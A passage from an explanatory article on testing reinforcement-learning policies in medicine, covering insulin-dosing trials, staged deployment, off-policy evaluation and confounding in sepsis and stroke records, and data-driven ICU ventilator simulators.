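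These are good results, but the trial had no control group. The patients had been admitted to hospital for high glucose, received standard meals and daily attention to their insulin, and would probably have improved under any competent doctor. To decide how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues assumed from earlier studies and their hospital's data that adjustment by clinicians would lower average glucose by 45 mg/dL, from about 198, which is the same drop they later measured with the program's help.

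The doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten. If those were the dangerous ones, the low rate of hypoglycaemia reflects the doctors' judgement more than the policy's safety. Sixteen patients over five days provide at most 80 patient-days. Even if episodes of severe hypoglycaemia occur independently, seeing none in 80 days is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 14 per patient per year.

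### A randomised trial of a different program

A larger trial from the same hospital included a control group, which RL-DITR's trial lacked. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses from a program called iNCDSS or from senior endocrinologists. Doctors reviewed the program's doses and adopted 752 of 760. Over five days, time in range was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the program met the preset limit of no more than 6 points worse. Patients in both groups spent about 3% of the time with glucose between 54 and 70 mg/dL, and no one had severe hypoglycemia.

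Ying and colleagues trace their program to an earlier pilot by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. This is therefore not the randomised trial of RL-DITR, although the hospital, several of the researchers and the task are the same. The pilot's program uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees to make a prediction. It learned from 38,406 recorded insulin doses, with no simulator and no trial and error.

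In the pilot, which had no control group, 23 patients received its advice for a week. Their average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L (about 203 to 142 mg/dL). The fall was larger than with RL-DITR, but over a longer period and in different patients. The two pilots provide no evidence that reinforcement learning added anything to careful imitation. Showing that it did would require a trial comparing RL-DITR with both the simpler program and doctors.

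The benefit may also come from adjusting doses often, whatever method chooses them. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which a voice assistant adjusted insulin using clinician-approved rules. It adjusted each patient's insulin 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times under usual care. Glucose reached its target in 81% of patients with the assistant and 25% of those under usual care.

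### The Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor

Unlike RL-DITR, which finished learning before the trial began, the Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor (ABBA) continues to adapt to the person using it. Researchers in Bern have developed ABBA over several years. *A Dual Mode Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version that used the previous day's glucose levels to suggest background and mealtime insulin. The current version is an *actor-critic* program. One part, the actor, chooses the doses. Another part, the critic, estimates how good the results will be, and this estimate determines which way the actor adjusts.

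*Personalized Insulin Adjustment With Reinforcement Learning* (Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues, 2025) tested ABBA, a reinforcement learning insulin adviser, on 101 virtual adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2. Compared with a standard dose adviser, ABBA increased time in range by 9.5 percentage points in type 1 and 11.8 in type 2, and reduced both high and low glucose. Over two months, time in range rose by 11.9 points in type 1 and 7.7 in type 2 with ABBA, but by less than 1.5 points with the standard adviser.

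The gains varied widely between virtual patients, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 10.8 points. If the gains were normally distributed, about one in nine virtual patients with type 1 diabetes and one in seven with type 2 did worse with ABBA than with the standard adviser. Because ABBA adapts to each individual, these patients deserve as much attention as the average gain.

People can also decline advice. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of another adaptive adviser, ABC4D, which adjusts mealtime doses by looking up similar past meals. Users accepted 78.7% of its suggestions, compared with 93.5% of an ordinary calculator's, and their time in range improved no more than with the calculator. A similar system, PEPPER, also showed no significant benefit. Neither system used reinforcement learning, but ABBA's users will also have to decide at every meal whether to accept its advice.

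ARTORG Center's *AI for personalized diabetes management* reports a first feasibility study of ABBA in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. According to Eurice's *Personalising Diabetes Care in Europe and Beyond*, a larger trial has begun in Denmark, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as part of the MELISSA project. The trial's platform combines the insulin adviser with automatic meal assessment. If glucose control improves, the investigators will need a way to tell whether better doses or better carbohydrate estimates were responsible.

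### Other trials of learned insulin policies

Rodrigues and colleagues searched three medical databases up to 24 July 2026 for randomised trials of AI systems that help manage insulin. They found seven, including the iNCDSS trial, and described none of the systems as trained by reinforcement learning. So there still seems to be no randomised evidence that a reinforcement learning policy doses insulin better or more safely than existing methods.

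In a smaller study, *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested a program for two situations in which standard dose formulas work badly. A fatty meal requires extra insulin and exercise after a meal requires less, but the size of the change differs from person to person. The registry entry, AI Analytics' *A Learning Algorithm for MDI Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes*, lists 15 participants, which is enough to test whether people can use such a program but a small number for comparing rates of hypoglycaemia.

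A randomised trial of automatic dosing is also registered. Its investigators added a mealtime-dose program, trained by reinforcement learning, to an existing insulin controller called AIDANET. Under the plan in TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, participants use the existing controller at home for a week, spend three days in a hotel, and then go home for another week with the learned program switched on. Tundra Space's May 2025 listing, from when the trial was still recruiting, gives a target of 16 participants and a completion date of July 2025.

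### Releasing a policy in stages

The hotel stay provides a period of supervised use before unsupervised use. A full sequence would give a learned insulin policy control in stages, with a decision at each one about whether to continue.

| Stage | Who decides the dose | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Clinicians or an existing controller, without seeing the policy's dose | Whether the software copes with live data, and where its doses differ from current practice |
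| Advice with approval | A clinician who sees the policy's dose | How patients do when the policy and clinician work together, and which doses clinicians reject |
| Supervised automatic dosing | The policy, with staff ready to take over | How patients respond to the policy's own sequence of doses |

During silent running, nobody receives the policy's doses, so it cannot hurt anyone. But every reading reflects the doses actually given, as it did when the propofol policy ran on recordings of real operations. Silent running can therefore reveal a missing reading, a mistake in units or an alarming dose, but it cannot show how a whole day of the policy's doses would affect a patient.

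Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers ran a neural network alongside the conventional controller it had learned to imitate. Given the same inputs, the two systems' insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. This was strong evidence that the network worked as intended, because it was supposed to match the controller. A reinforcement learning policy is supposed to improve on current practice, so some disagreement is expected. The team has to examine the largest disagreements one by one, because the average difference could be small even if a single dose were large enough to kill.

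RL-DITR's feasibility trial belongs to the stage of advice with approval, where the main risk is that approval becomes a formality. In the iNCDSS trial, doctors rejected only eight of 760 recommendations, which may mean that the advice was excellent or that the doctors had stopped looking closely. To distinguish between these explanations, a team could ask other clinicians to choose doses for a sample of patients before seeing the program's advice. It should also record every rejected dose and why it was rejected, because the policy would have given these doses on its own.

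Automatic dosing removes that check, so the policy needs a shield that caps its doses and an ordinary controller to fall back on. Supervision can also uncover failures that nobody thought to simulate, as when the propofol volunteers fell asleep. But a few supervised days cannot establish that severe hypoglycaemia is rare. To rule out a rate above one episode per patient per year with 95% confidence, a team would need about three patient-years (nearly 1,100 patient-days) without an episode, while sixteen people using a program for a week provide 112 patient-days.

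A policy that keeps learning complicates every stage, because the doses it recommends next month may differ from those the team has tested. Designers can limit how much the doses can change in a day or a week. If a recommended dose would fall outside the tested range, the policy can return to giving advice that a clinician has to approve.

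## Sepsis: judging a policy from past records

A team can begin testing an insulin policy on a few supervised patients because the effect of a dose on glucose can be measured within hours. In sepsis, the most important outcome is whether the patient is alive weeks later, and a few dozen patients are too few to tell whether a policy changes that. Researchers have therefore relied on hospital records both to learn sepsis policies and to judge them.

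Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls dangerously, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels). Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off blood to tissues. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the best-known attempt to learn the right doses, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They called their policy the AI Clinician.

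### A simulator made by counting

Later sepsis studies mostly kept the AI Clinician's set-up, which Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) describe in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*. Each patient's record runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps, which gives at most 18 decisions. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor give 25 possible actions, and the outcome is whether the patient dies within 90 days.

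Komorowski and colleagues first sorted the patients' vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements into 750 clusters, so that each patient was in one of 750 states at every step. They then estimated the transition probabilities by counting:

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{N(s, a)}$$

Here *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times doctors chose action *a* in state *s*, and *N*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the number of those times the patient was in state *s′* four hours later. If doctors gave one combination of doses 40 times in a state, and the patient moved to another particular state 10 of those times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25.

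The resulting table is a small simulator, and *policy iteration* finds the best policy in it exactly. The algorithm starts with any policy and calculates the value of every state under it by solving 750 linear equations with 750 unknowns. It then switches to the highest-value action in each state, recalculates all the values, and repeats until no switch would improve them.

The policy is optimal only for the table, which has 18,750 combinations of 750 states and 25 actions. About 17,000 hospital admissions provide roughly ten examples of each combination on average. Komorowski and colleagues left out actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state, which is a simple form of conservative learning.

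The original AI Clinician paper estimated that the system's treatment choices had a higher value than the doctors' choices. The paper also reported that, in a second database from other American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the system's recommendations. Both claims rest on records of patients whom doctors had treated without the AI Clinician.

### Counting the patients who happened to match

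Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, use sepsis as their running example of off-policy evaluation. The most direct method looks for patients who received what the new policy would have given them. If doctors gave a treatment to 30% of similar patients, each of those patients has to stand for 1/0.3, or 3.3, patients. For a sequence of decisions, these factors multiply:

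$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

*G* is the total reward of patient *i*, π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and *b* is the probability that the doctors would choose it. The product *w* is the patient's *importance weight*. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

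Estimates that are correct on average can still vary enormously between datasets. Suppose the new policy recommends a single action at each of ten steps, and doctors chose that action with probability 0.3 each time. The chance that a patient's treatment matches throughout is 0.3 to the power 10, or about 6 in a million. Among 10,000 patients, the expected number of matches is 0.06. About 94% of such datasets contain no match, so the estimate is zero. The rest usually contain one matching patient, who has a weight of about 169,000. To expect 100 matching patients, the evaluators would need about 17 million records.

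A policy closer to current practice is much easier to evaluate. If doctors chose the policy's action with probability 0.9 at each step, about 3,500 of the 10,000 patients would have treatment that matched the policy throughout.

*Weighted importance sampling*, the method behind the AI Clinician's estimated gains, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

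This introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes. If only one patient's treatment matches the policy and that patient survives, the estimated survival rate is still 100%. To avoid relying on so few patients, evaluators often soften the policy, for example by giving the recommended action a probability of 99% and dividing the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Every patient then has some weight, but the few with the most matches still largely determine the estimate.

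The *effective sample size* measures how bad this is:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Five patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 5. If one has a weight of 100 and the other four have weights of 1, the effective sample size is 1.08, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient. The effective sample size can be very small even when there are few decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a policy that chooses anti-clotting drugs after a stroke. The policy makes only two decisions per patient, yet 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, because it often recommended treatments that doctors seldom gave.

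### Filling the gaps with a model

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the weights. It trains a network to predict the total reward that follows each action if the new policy makes all later decisions. The training target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

which differs from the target in Q-learning only because it uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one. All patients contribute, whether or not they match. But where doctors seldom gave the recommended treatment, the network has to extrapolate, just as it did for the untried eight units of insulin.

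Some studies skip this step and report the values the learning algorithm calculated while choosing the policy. Those values are too high for the same reason that the best-looking policy in a simulator tends to do worse than expected. In about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that they overstated the policy's advantage by a factor of 5 to 131 compared with fitted Q-evaluation.

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them. For a single decision it is

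$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Bigl[\hat Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + w_i\bigl(G_i - \hat Q(s_i, a_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Suppose the model predicts that 80% of patients would survive on the recommended treatment, but the true figure is 70%. Doctors gave that treatment to 30% of patients. Everyone who received something else has a weight of zero and contributes the prediction, 0.8. A treated patient who survived contributes 0.8 + 0.2/0.3, or 1.47, and one who died contributes 0.8 − 0.8/0.3, or −1.87. The average over all patients is 0.70, so the correction removes the model's error.

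The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities of the doctors' choices are right. With many decisions, however, the corrections again contain products of weights, so the estimates again vary widely. Neither the model nor the weights can correct for a factor that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome but is missing from the records.

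### When sicker patients get more of the drug

The most obvious candidate is the severity of the illness. In this invented example, a vasopressor cuts the risk of death by a fifth for every patient who receives it, and doctors mostly give it to the severely ill.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 less ill patients | 50 | 4 (8%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
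| 500 severely ill patients | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 450 | 164 (36%) | 550 | 95 (17%) |

If the state does not include severity, a model fitted to these records learns only the bottom row. It predicts that withholding the drug from everyone would lower mortality from the current 26% to 17%, but mortality would actually rise to 30%.

Off-policy evaluation has the same error when it leaves out severity. Every untreated patient gets the same weight, so the estimate for "never treat" is again 17%. The evaluation would therefore appear to confirm a harmful policy, and a larger hospital database would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

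If the records do include severity, the weights solve the problem. Doctors treated one in ten of the less ill patients and eight in ten of the severely ill, so each treated patient gets a weight of 10 if less ill and 1.25 if severely ill. The estimated mortality if everyone received the drug is then 24%. The same calculation for the untreated patients gives 30% if no one received it, and both estimates are correct.

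Real records contain many signs of severity, such as blood pressure and lactate, but doctors also react to things that nobody records, like how a patient looks. Clustering can hide severity even when the records contain it. The AI Clinician treats all patients in a cluster as identical, so if doctors gave more of a drug to the sicker patients in each cluster, the counted transitions make the drug look worse than it is.

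Confounding can also run in the other direction. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors stop vasopressors, so the records link stopping these drugs with death. A policy trained to imitate doctors could learn from such cases to withdraw vasopressors from patients with very low blood pressure, some of whom might have recovered. Studies usually exclude palliative patients, but that works only if researchers can identify them.

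### Criticism of the AI Clinician

Confounding undermines the second part of the AI Clinician's claim, that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched its recommendations. In the invented example, a useless policy that never recommends the drug passes the same test, because mortality was 17% among patients whose treatment matched it and 36% among the others. Patients who receive far more vasopressor than a policy recommends are often those whose blood pressure the doctors could not raise, and they die more often however good the policy is.

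Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned the AI Clinician's advice more directly, by examining the treatments it recommended for individual patients. Komorowski and colleagues published a longer explanation of their method in the same year. Three of these five researchers had also written guidelines with Gottesman and colleagues. According to Rhee, the guidelines list seven pitfalls in evaluating such policies, including a poor choice of estimator and too little analysis of confounding. The developers therefore agreed with their critics on much of what could go wrong. They disagreed mainly about how much weight to give good results on past records.

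In 2022, Festor and colleagues, including some of the AI Clinician's original developers, defined four hazardous kinds of decision in sepsis treatment and counted how often each occurred. For patients in past records, the AI Clinician recommended three of the four less often than doctors had made them, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage these decisions and retrained the policy. Counting hazardous decisions gives better evidence than estimating mortality, because nobody has to guess what would have happened to the patients. But the count covers only four known mistakes, and a policy can avoid all of them and still choose poor doses.

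### Whether the weights make patients comparable

Evaluators can't test for factors missing from the records, but they can check whether the weights make the treated and untreated groups similar on the recorded ones. In the invented example, 89% of treated patients were severely ill, against 18% of untreated ones. After correct weighting, the share is 50% in both groups. Statisticians call this *covariate balance*. If a recorded factor remains unbalanced, either the estimated probabilities are wrong or something else influenced the doctors. A trustworthy comparison requires balance, but balance on the recorded factors doesn't guarantee one, since an unrecorded factor may remain unbalanced.

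Spear and colleagues applied this check to the standard sepsis set-up. Earlier studies with continuous patient states had not estimated the doctors' probabilities, so the team trained its own models to predict which of the 25 actions a doctor would choose. In the test data, weighting made the treatment groups more alike for only the first two of up to 18 decisions. From the third onwards, it usually made them less alike.

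The number of possible treatment histories explains much of this. There are 25 possible actions at the first step and 15,625 possible sequences after three steps, so most sequences soon have very few patients or none. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five levels of fluid, weighting helped for the first four decisions.

They also found a problem with capping extreme weights, the usual remedy. Late in a patient's stay, nearly every weight is above the cap, so nearly all patients get the same weight and the comparison is in effect unweighted. Capped weights still seemed to improve the balance at every step, but the apparent improvement shrank towards zero late in the stay, without the sharp deterioration that would warn the evaluator. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as weighted importance sampling does, had much the same effect.

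Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the balance check is too noisy to assess decisions over such a long period. Their analysis used only two random splits of the data and can't distinguish between these explanations. But a claim of improved survival needs some evidence that the comparisons behind it are fair, and the balance check provides none for most of the 18 decisions.

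### Testing the estimators

In a simulator, researchers can test an estimator by running the policy and comparing its actual performance with the estimate. Hargrave and colleagues did this in EpiCare, the benchmark of artificial diseases. They trained policies on records from simulated clinical trials, applied five common off-policy estimators, and then ran each policy on 1,000 new patients. They judged that the estimators did not predict the policies' performance reliably enough to be trusted.

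The simulated trials assigned treatments at random, with probabilities that did not depend on the patient's hidden disease, so severity could not confound the results. They also provided far more episodes than most hospital datasets. Estimators that fail under these favourable conditions will probably not do better on real sepsis records, although EpiCare's diseases are invented and an estimator's accuracy varies from problem to problem.

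The direct tests also showed that a plain deep Q-network earned more reward than IQL, a more cautious algorithm, but caused more adverse events. An estimate of average reward would have missed the difference in adverse events.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the *ICU-Sepsis* benchmark from real sepsis records. Like the AI Clinician's model, it is a table of states, actions and probabilities in which researchers can test any policy. They found it difficult even for leading algorithms, but they warn against using it to draw conclusions about medical practice. Any confounding in the records carries over into the table, so the best policy in the table may not be good for patients.

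Real records don't reveal a policy's true value, but researchers can check whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes in the method, and often it doesn't. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports that learned sepsis policies changed substantially with the choice of input measurements, the length of a time step, the reward and the random seed. Two runs of the same program on the same records can therefore recommend different treatment for the same patient because of the seed, which has no medical meaning.

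*Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. Under some combinations of estimator and reward, policies that chose treatments at random scored better than learned ones. Random treatment is unlikely to be better for patients, so those combinations are not reliable for judging learned policies. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, recommends comparing learned policies with simple rules and ordinary supervised learning, and looking separately at groups of patients who might benefit more.

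Two estimators can also disagree about a simple question. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) uses sepsis records to compare always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them, using an organ failure score in which lower is better. A conventional estimator gives 66.3 for "always" and 67.2 for "never", with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A new estimator, which allows for actions missing from the records, gives 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that do not overlap. The records alone do not show which estimator is right, so an evaluator's choice of method could determine whether the finding is "no clear difference" or "fluids clearly help".

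Shorter time steps might solve some of these problems but worsen others. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun obtained the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours instead of the usual four. This makes medical sense because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours. But one-hour steps turn 18 decisions into 72, and each additional decision makes it less likely that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout.

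### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

In the stroke study, Rhee used records from 20 Korean hospitals to learn which anti-clotting drugs to give during the acute phase and at discharge. The study covered five families of offline algorithms and 14 rewards, though not every combination of them. Most of the rewards depended on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

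For the main algorithm, conservative Q-learning, fitted Q-evaluation gave the following gains over the doctors' decisions. A gain of 0.167 corresponds to one point on the Rankin scale.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Outcome adjusted for condition at admission | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
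| Adjusted outcome, unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted outcome and adjusted penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

The second row looks like strong evidence, with a *p*-value of 0.0002. It also has an E-value of 18. The E-value is a common check for hidden confounding that measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Only an implausibly strong factor could explain away this result, although Rhee had to use a non-standard conversion to calculate the E-value.

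Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment. This model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, so the raw reward mostly reflected how ill patients were when they arrived. With an adjusted reward, defined as the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. The gain in the one-year analysis also disappeared, falling from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

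Rhee concludes that severity had affected the estimate through the reward, a problem the E-value cannot detect. This explanation seems incomplete. Both policies are evaluated on the same patients, so subtracting a number fixed at admission should lower both values equally and not change the difference between them. The adjusted rewards also omit a separate penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the algorithm learned a new policy for each reward. These changes may explain part of the drop, but error in the estimates probably explains much of the rest. The gain changed by nearly 0.017 between the second and fourth rows, which is more than the largest gain in the table.

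On either explanation, the original result was not evidence of a better treatment. It was also tiny, at +0.0101, or 6% of a point on the Rankin scale. There may have been little to gain, because more than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that promotes clots, were already receiving the drugs that guidelines recommend. Nearly all the recorded features were also the same at both decisions, so the policy had little new information to use. The null result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning would fail in a disease where the patient's condition changes from hour to hour and doctors disagree more.

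Based on this experience, Rhee proposes a checklist for offline studies. It requires fitted Q-evaluation, an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients, an analysis of hidden confounding, an adjusted reward, confirmation by methods outside reinforcement learning, and results that hold up in subgroups. The stroke study's effective sample size was 1/48 of the required minimum. The AI Clinician paper and two other widely cited studies did not report fitted Q-evaluation. Nobody has yet tested whether findings from studies that pass the checklist are more likely to hold in patients.

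### What records can rule out

Records are more useful for rejecting a policy than for approving one. Suppose a team has trained a sepsis policy in a simulator and has the records of 10,000 patients. The team can run the simulator with the recorded doses and compare the predicted blood pressures with the measured ones. A large discrepancy is enough to reject the simulator for those conditions. A close match supports its predictions for doses that doctors gave, but doesn't confirm its predictions for other doses, as shown by the two insulin models that fitted the data from the same lunches equally well.

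The team can also check the policy's recommendations without estimating mortality. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes changing a patient's recorded physiology in a controlled way and checking whether the recommendation changes as treatment guidelines would require. For example, a policy fails this check if it reduces the vasopressor when the team lowers the blood pressure in a record.

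Before using an off-policy estimator, the team should test it on policies that are obviously bad, such as random dosing or never treating anyone. If it scores these above the doctors' treatment, the team should not trust a higher score for the new policy either.

A favourable estimate is most trustworthy when the policy departs from current practice in only a few decisions. If it differs only in the first dose of vasopressor, many recorded patients will have received the treatment it recommends, and the team can check whether they were otherwise comparable. The team still has to assume that no unrecorded factor influenced the doctors' choice. If the policy departs from current practice at most steps, the estimate depends on a few patients or on a model's extrapolation.

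Confirming a benefit would take a randomised trial, which would balance unrecorded severity between the groups on average. If the policy lowered mortality from 26% to 24%, a trial would need about 7,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because such a trial would be expensive, it makes sense to search the records for faults first.

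## Intensive-care simulators learned from data

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Engineers can test a ventilator controller on a mechanical lung in a laboratory, whereas a trial of a sepsis policy would need thousands of patients. Suo and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, fitted a simulator to pressure readings from a mechanical lung, trained a controller in the simulator, and then tested the controller on the lung itself. Researchers rarely run an equivalent of this final test when the simulator is fitted to data from hospital patients.

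### A controller for a mechanical lung

In pressure-controlled ventilation, a clinician sets how airway pressure should change during each breath, and a controller adjusts a valve to follow that target. Overshooting the target can injure the lungs, and pressure that stays too low gives the patient too little air.

The same valve movement has different effects in different lungs. A simple model treats the lung as one balloon at the end of one tube:

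$$P = R\,\dot V + \frac{V}{C} + P_0$$

Here *P* is the airway pressure, *V* is the volume of air added, *V* with a dot is the flow, and *P*₀ is the pressure left at the end of a breath. *R* is the resistance of the tube, and *C*, the compliance, is how much air the balloon takes up per unit of pressure. *RC* sets how fast the lung fills. It is 0.4 seconds for a lung with a resistance of 20 cmH₂O per litre per second and a compliance of 20 mL per cmH₂O, and 0.05 seconds for one with a resistance of 5 and a compliance of 10. A PID controller tuned for one of these lungs may respond too slowly or oscillate in the other.

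The equation leaves out the valve, the hoses and the sensor delay, so Suo and colleagues learned the behaviour of the whole apparatus from data. They ran the ventilator on the test lung with varied valve commands and trained a neural network to predict the next pressure from recent pressures and commands. They deliberately made some commands differ from those an ordinary controller would give, a kind of variation that hospital records seldom contain.

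The controller is a second neural network, trained inside this simulator. Because the simulator is also a neural network, the training program could calculate how each of the controller's parameters affected the pressure error over a simulated breath and adjust them directly. This takes much less experience than trial and error.

On the physical lung, the learned controller followed the target pressures more closely than PID controllers, the usual method in commercial ventilators. A single learned controller also performed better than a single PID controller when the lung's resistance and compliance changed.

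The physical lung could expose the simulator's errors because it did not share them. If the network had mispredicted how quickly the valve responds, the controller would have missed its target on the physical lung, however well it did in simulation. But a test lung has no blood, no breathing muscles and no air sacs that can collapse. A patient may cough, try to breathe against the machine, or develop stiffer lungs within hours. The simulator's data also came from the same kind of test lung, so the experiment tested whether the controller could move from simulation to that apparatus, but not whether it would work on a patient.

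The bench test also takes the clinician's target pressure as given. A simulator for treatment decisions, such as whether a particular patient needs a higher pressure or more oxygen, has to predict how the patient's body responds.

### Looking up similar patients

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) make that prediction by looking up similar patients. Their simulator covers adults who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator. Every hour, the policy sets the percentage of oxygen in the supplied air and the number of breaths the ventilator delivers per minute. The patient's state consists of heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation (the oxygen in the blood as a percentage of the maximum it can carry), each sorted into bands.

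To simulate the next hour, the program compares the patient's last three hours, age and sex with 368,169 recorded examples from one hospital and finds the 100 most similar. It keeps those in which doctors chose the same two settings, and uses the changes that followed as the possible next steps. If 12 of the 100 match and oxygen saturation fell by one band in three of those 12, the simulated patient has a 25% chance of the same fall. If none match, the program flags the setting as anomalous and ends the run.

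A clinician can inspect the patients behind any prediction, which is impossible with a neural network. The program also flags some obvious mistakes. When one partly trained policy cut the oxygen from 90–100% to 35–40% while the patient's saturation was low, the program stopped it because no similar patient had received that treatment.

However, a single match among the 100 patients is enough for a setting to pass, and the prediction then copies what happened to that one patient. Even the 100 most similar patients may not be very similar, because there are about 50 trillion possible states. Chang and Kuo consider this sparsity the simulator's main limitation and note that the flag may also reject rare but valid treatments.

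The study used the simulator to compare seven offline algorithms. It built the simulator from 70% of the hospital's records and trained the algorithms on the other 30%, or on records from other American hospitals. A run succeeds when the patient meets the guideline criteria for breathing tube removal for six hours in a row. The criteria are a breathing rate of at most 30 breaths per minute, a heart rate of at most 130 beats per minute, and an oxygen saturation of at least 88% on no more than 50% oxygen. The table gives the results for policies trained on the same hospital's records and tested from 100 severely ill starting states.

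| Policy | Met the criteria | Stopped by the flag | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated doctors | 39% | 2% | 94.7 hours |
| Imitation of the recorded doctors | 92% | 8% | 19.2 hours |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 94% | 6% | 15.4 hours |
| Soft actor-critic | 94% | 6% | 16.0 hours |
| Conservative Q-learning | 95% | 5% | 16.5 hours |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 95% | 5% | 15.8 hours |
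| Deep Q-network | 95% | 5% | 16.1 hours |
| Double deep Q-network | 95% | 5% | 15.4 hours |

Chang and Kuo conclude that the learned policies outperform the doctors. But a policy that only imitates doctors reached 92%, so reinforcement learning added at most 3 points to a gain of 56. The simulated doctors are probably a poor stand-in for real ones. They choose settings at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in the records, so they would switch settings from hour to hour for no reason. An imitation policy normally picks the most likely setting every time.

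The simulator also seems far too easy. For every policy except the simulated doctors, the first two columns add up to 100%. So under those policies, every severely ill patient met the criteria, typically in less than a day, unless the policy chose a setting that triggered the flag. No simulated patient can die, because a run ends only with success, a flag or the 120-hour time limit.

A patient can also meet the criteria while still being unable to breathe without a machine. The policy controls the oxygen percentage, which is one of the criteria, and the machine's breathing rate, which influences another. Before removing the tube, doctors also consider whether the patient is awake, can cough and can manage without support, but the simulated state includes none of this information.

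The flag was more informative about policies trained on the other hospitals' records. Soft actor-critic chose a flagged setting in 69% of the runs with severely ill patients, compared with 6% to 8% for the other six algorithms. It had done as well as the others when trained on records from the simulator's own hospital, so training on those records alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Modelling the time between measurements

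Hourly steps fit ventilator settings reasonably well, but staff take blood samples at irregular times and more often when a patient gets worse. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of sepsis simulators in which any amount of time can pass between decisions. The state has six measurements: oxygen saturation, oxygen pressure in the arteries, bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble), level of consciousness, urine output, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The treatments are oxygen, intravenous fluid and vasopressors.

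The simulators add a learned correction to simple equations for physiology:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{physiology}}(x, u) + \text{NN}(x, u)$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* the treatment and NN a neural network. For lactate, the physiological part is

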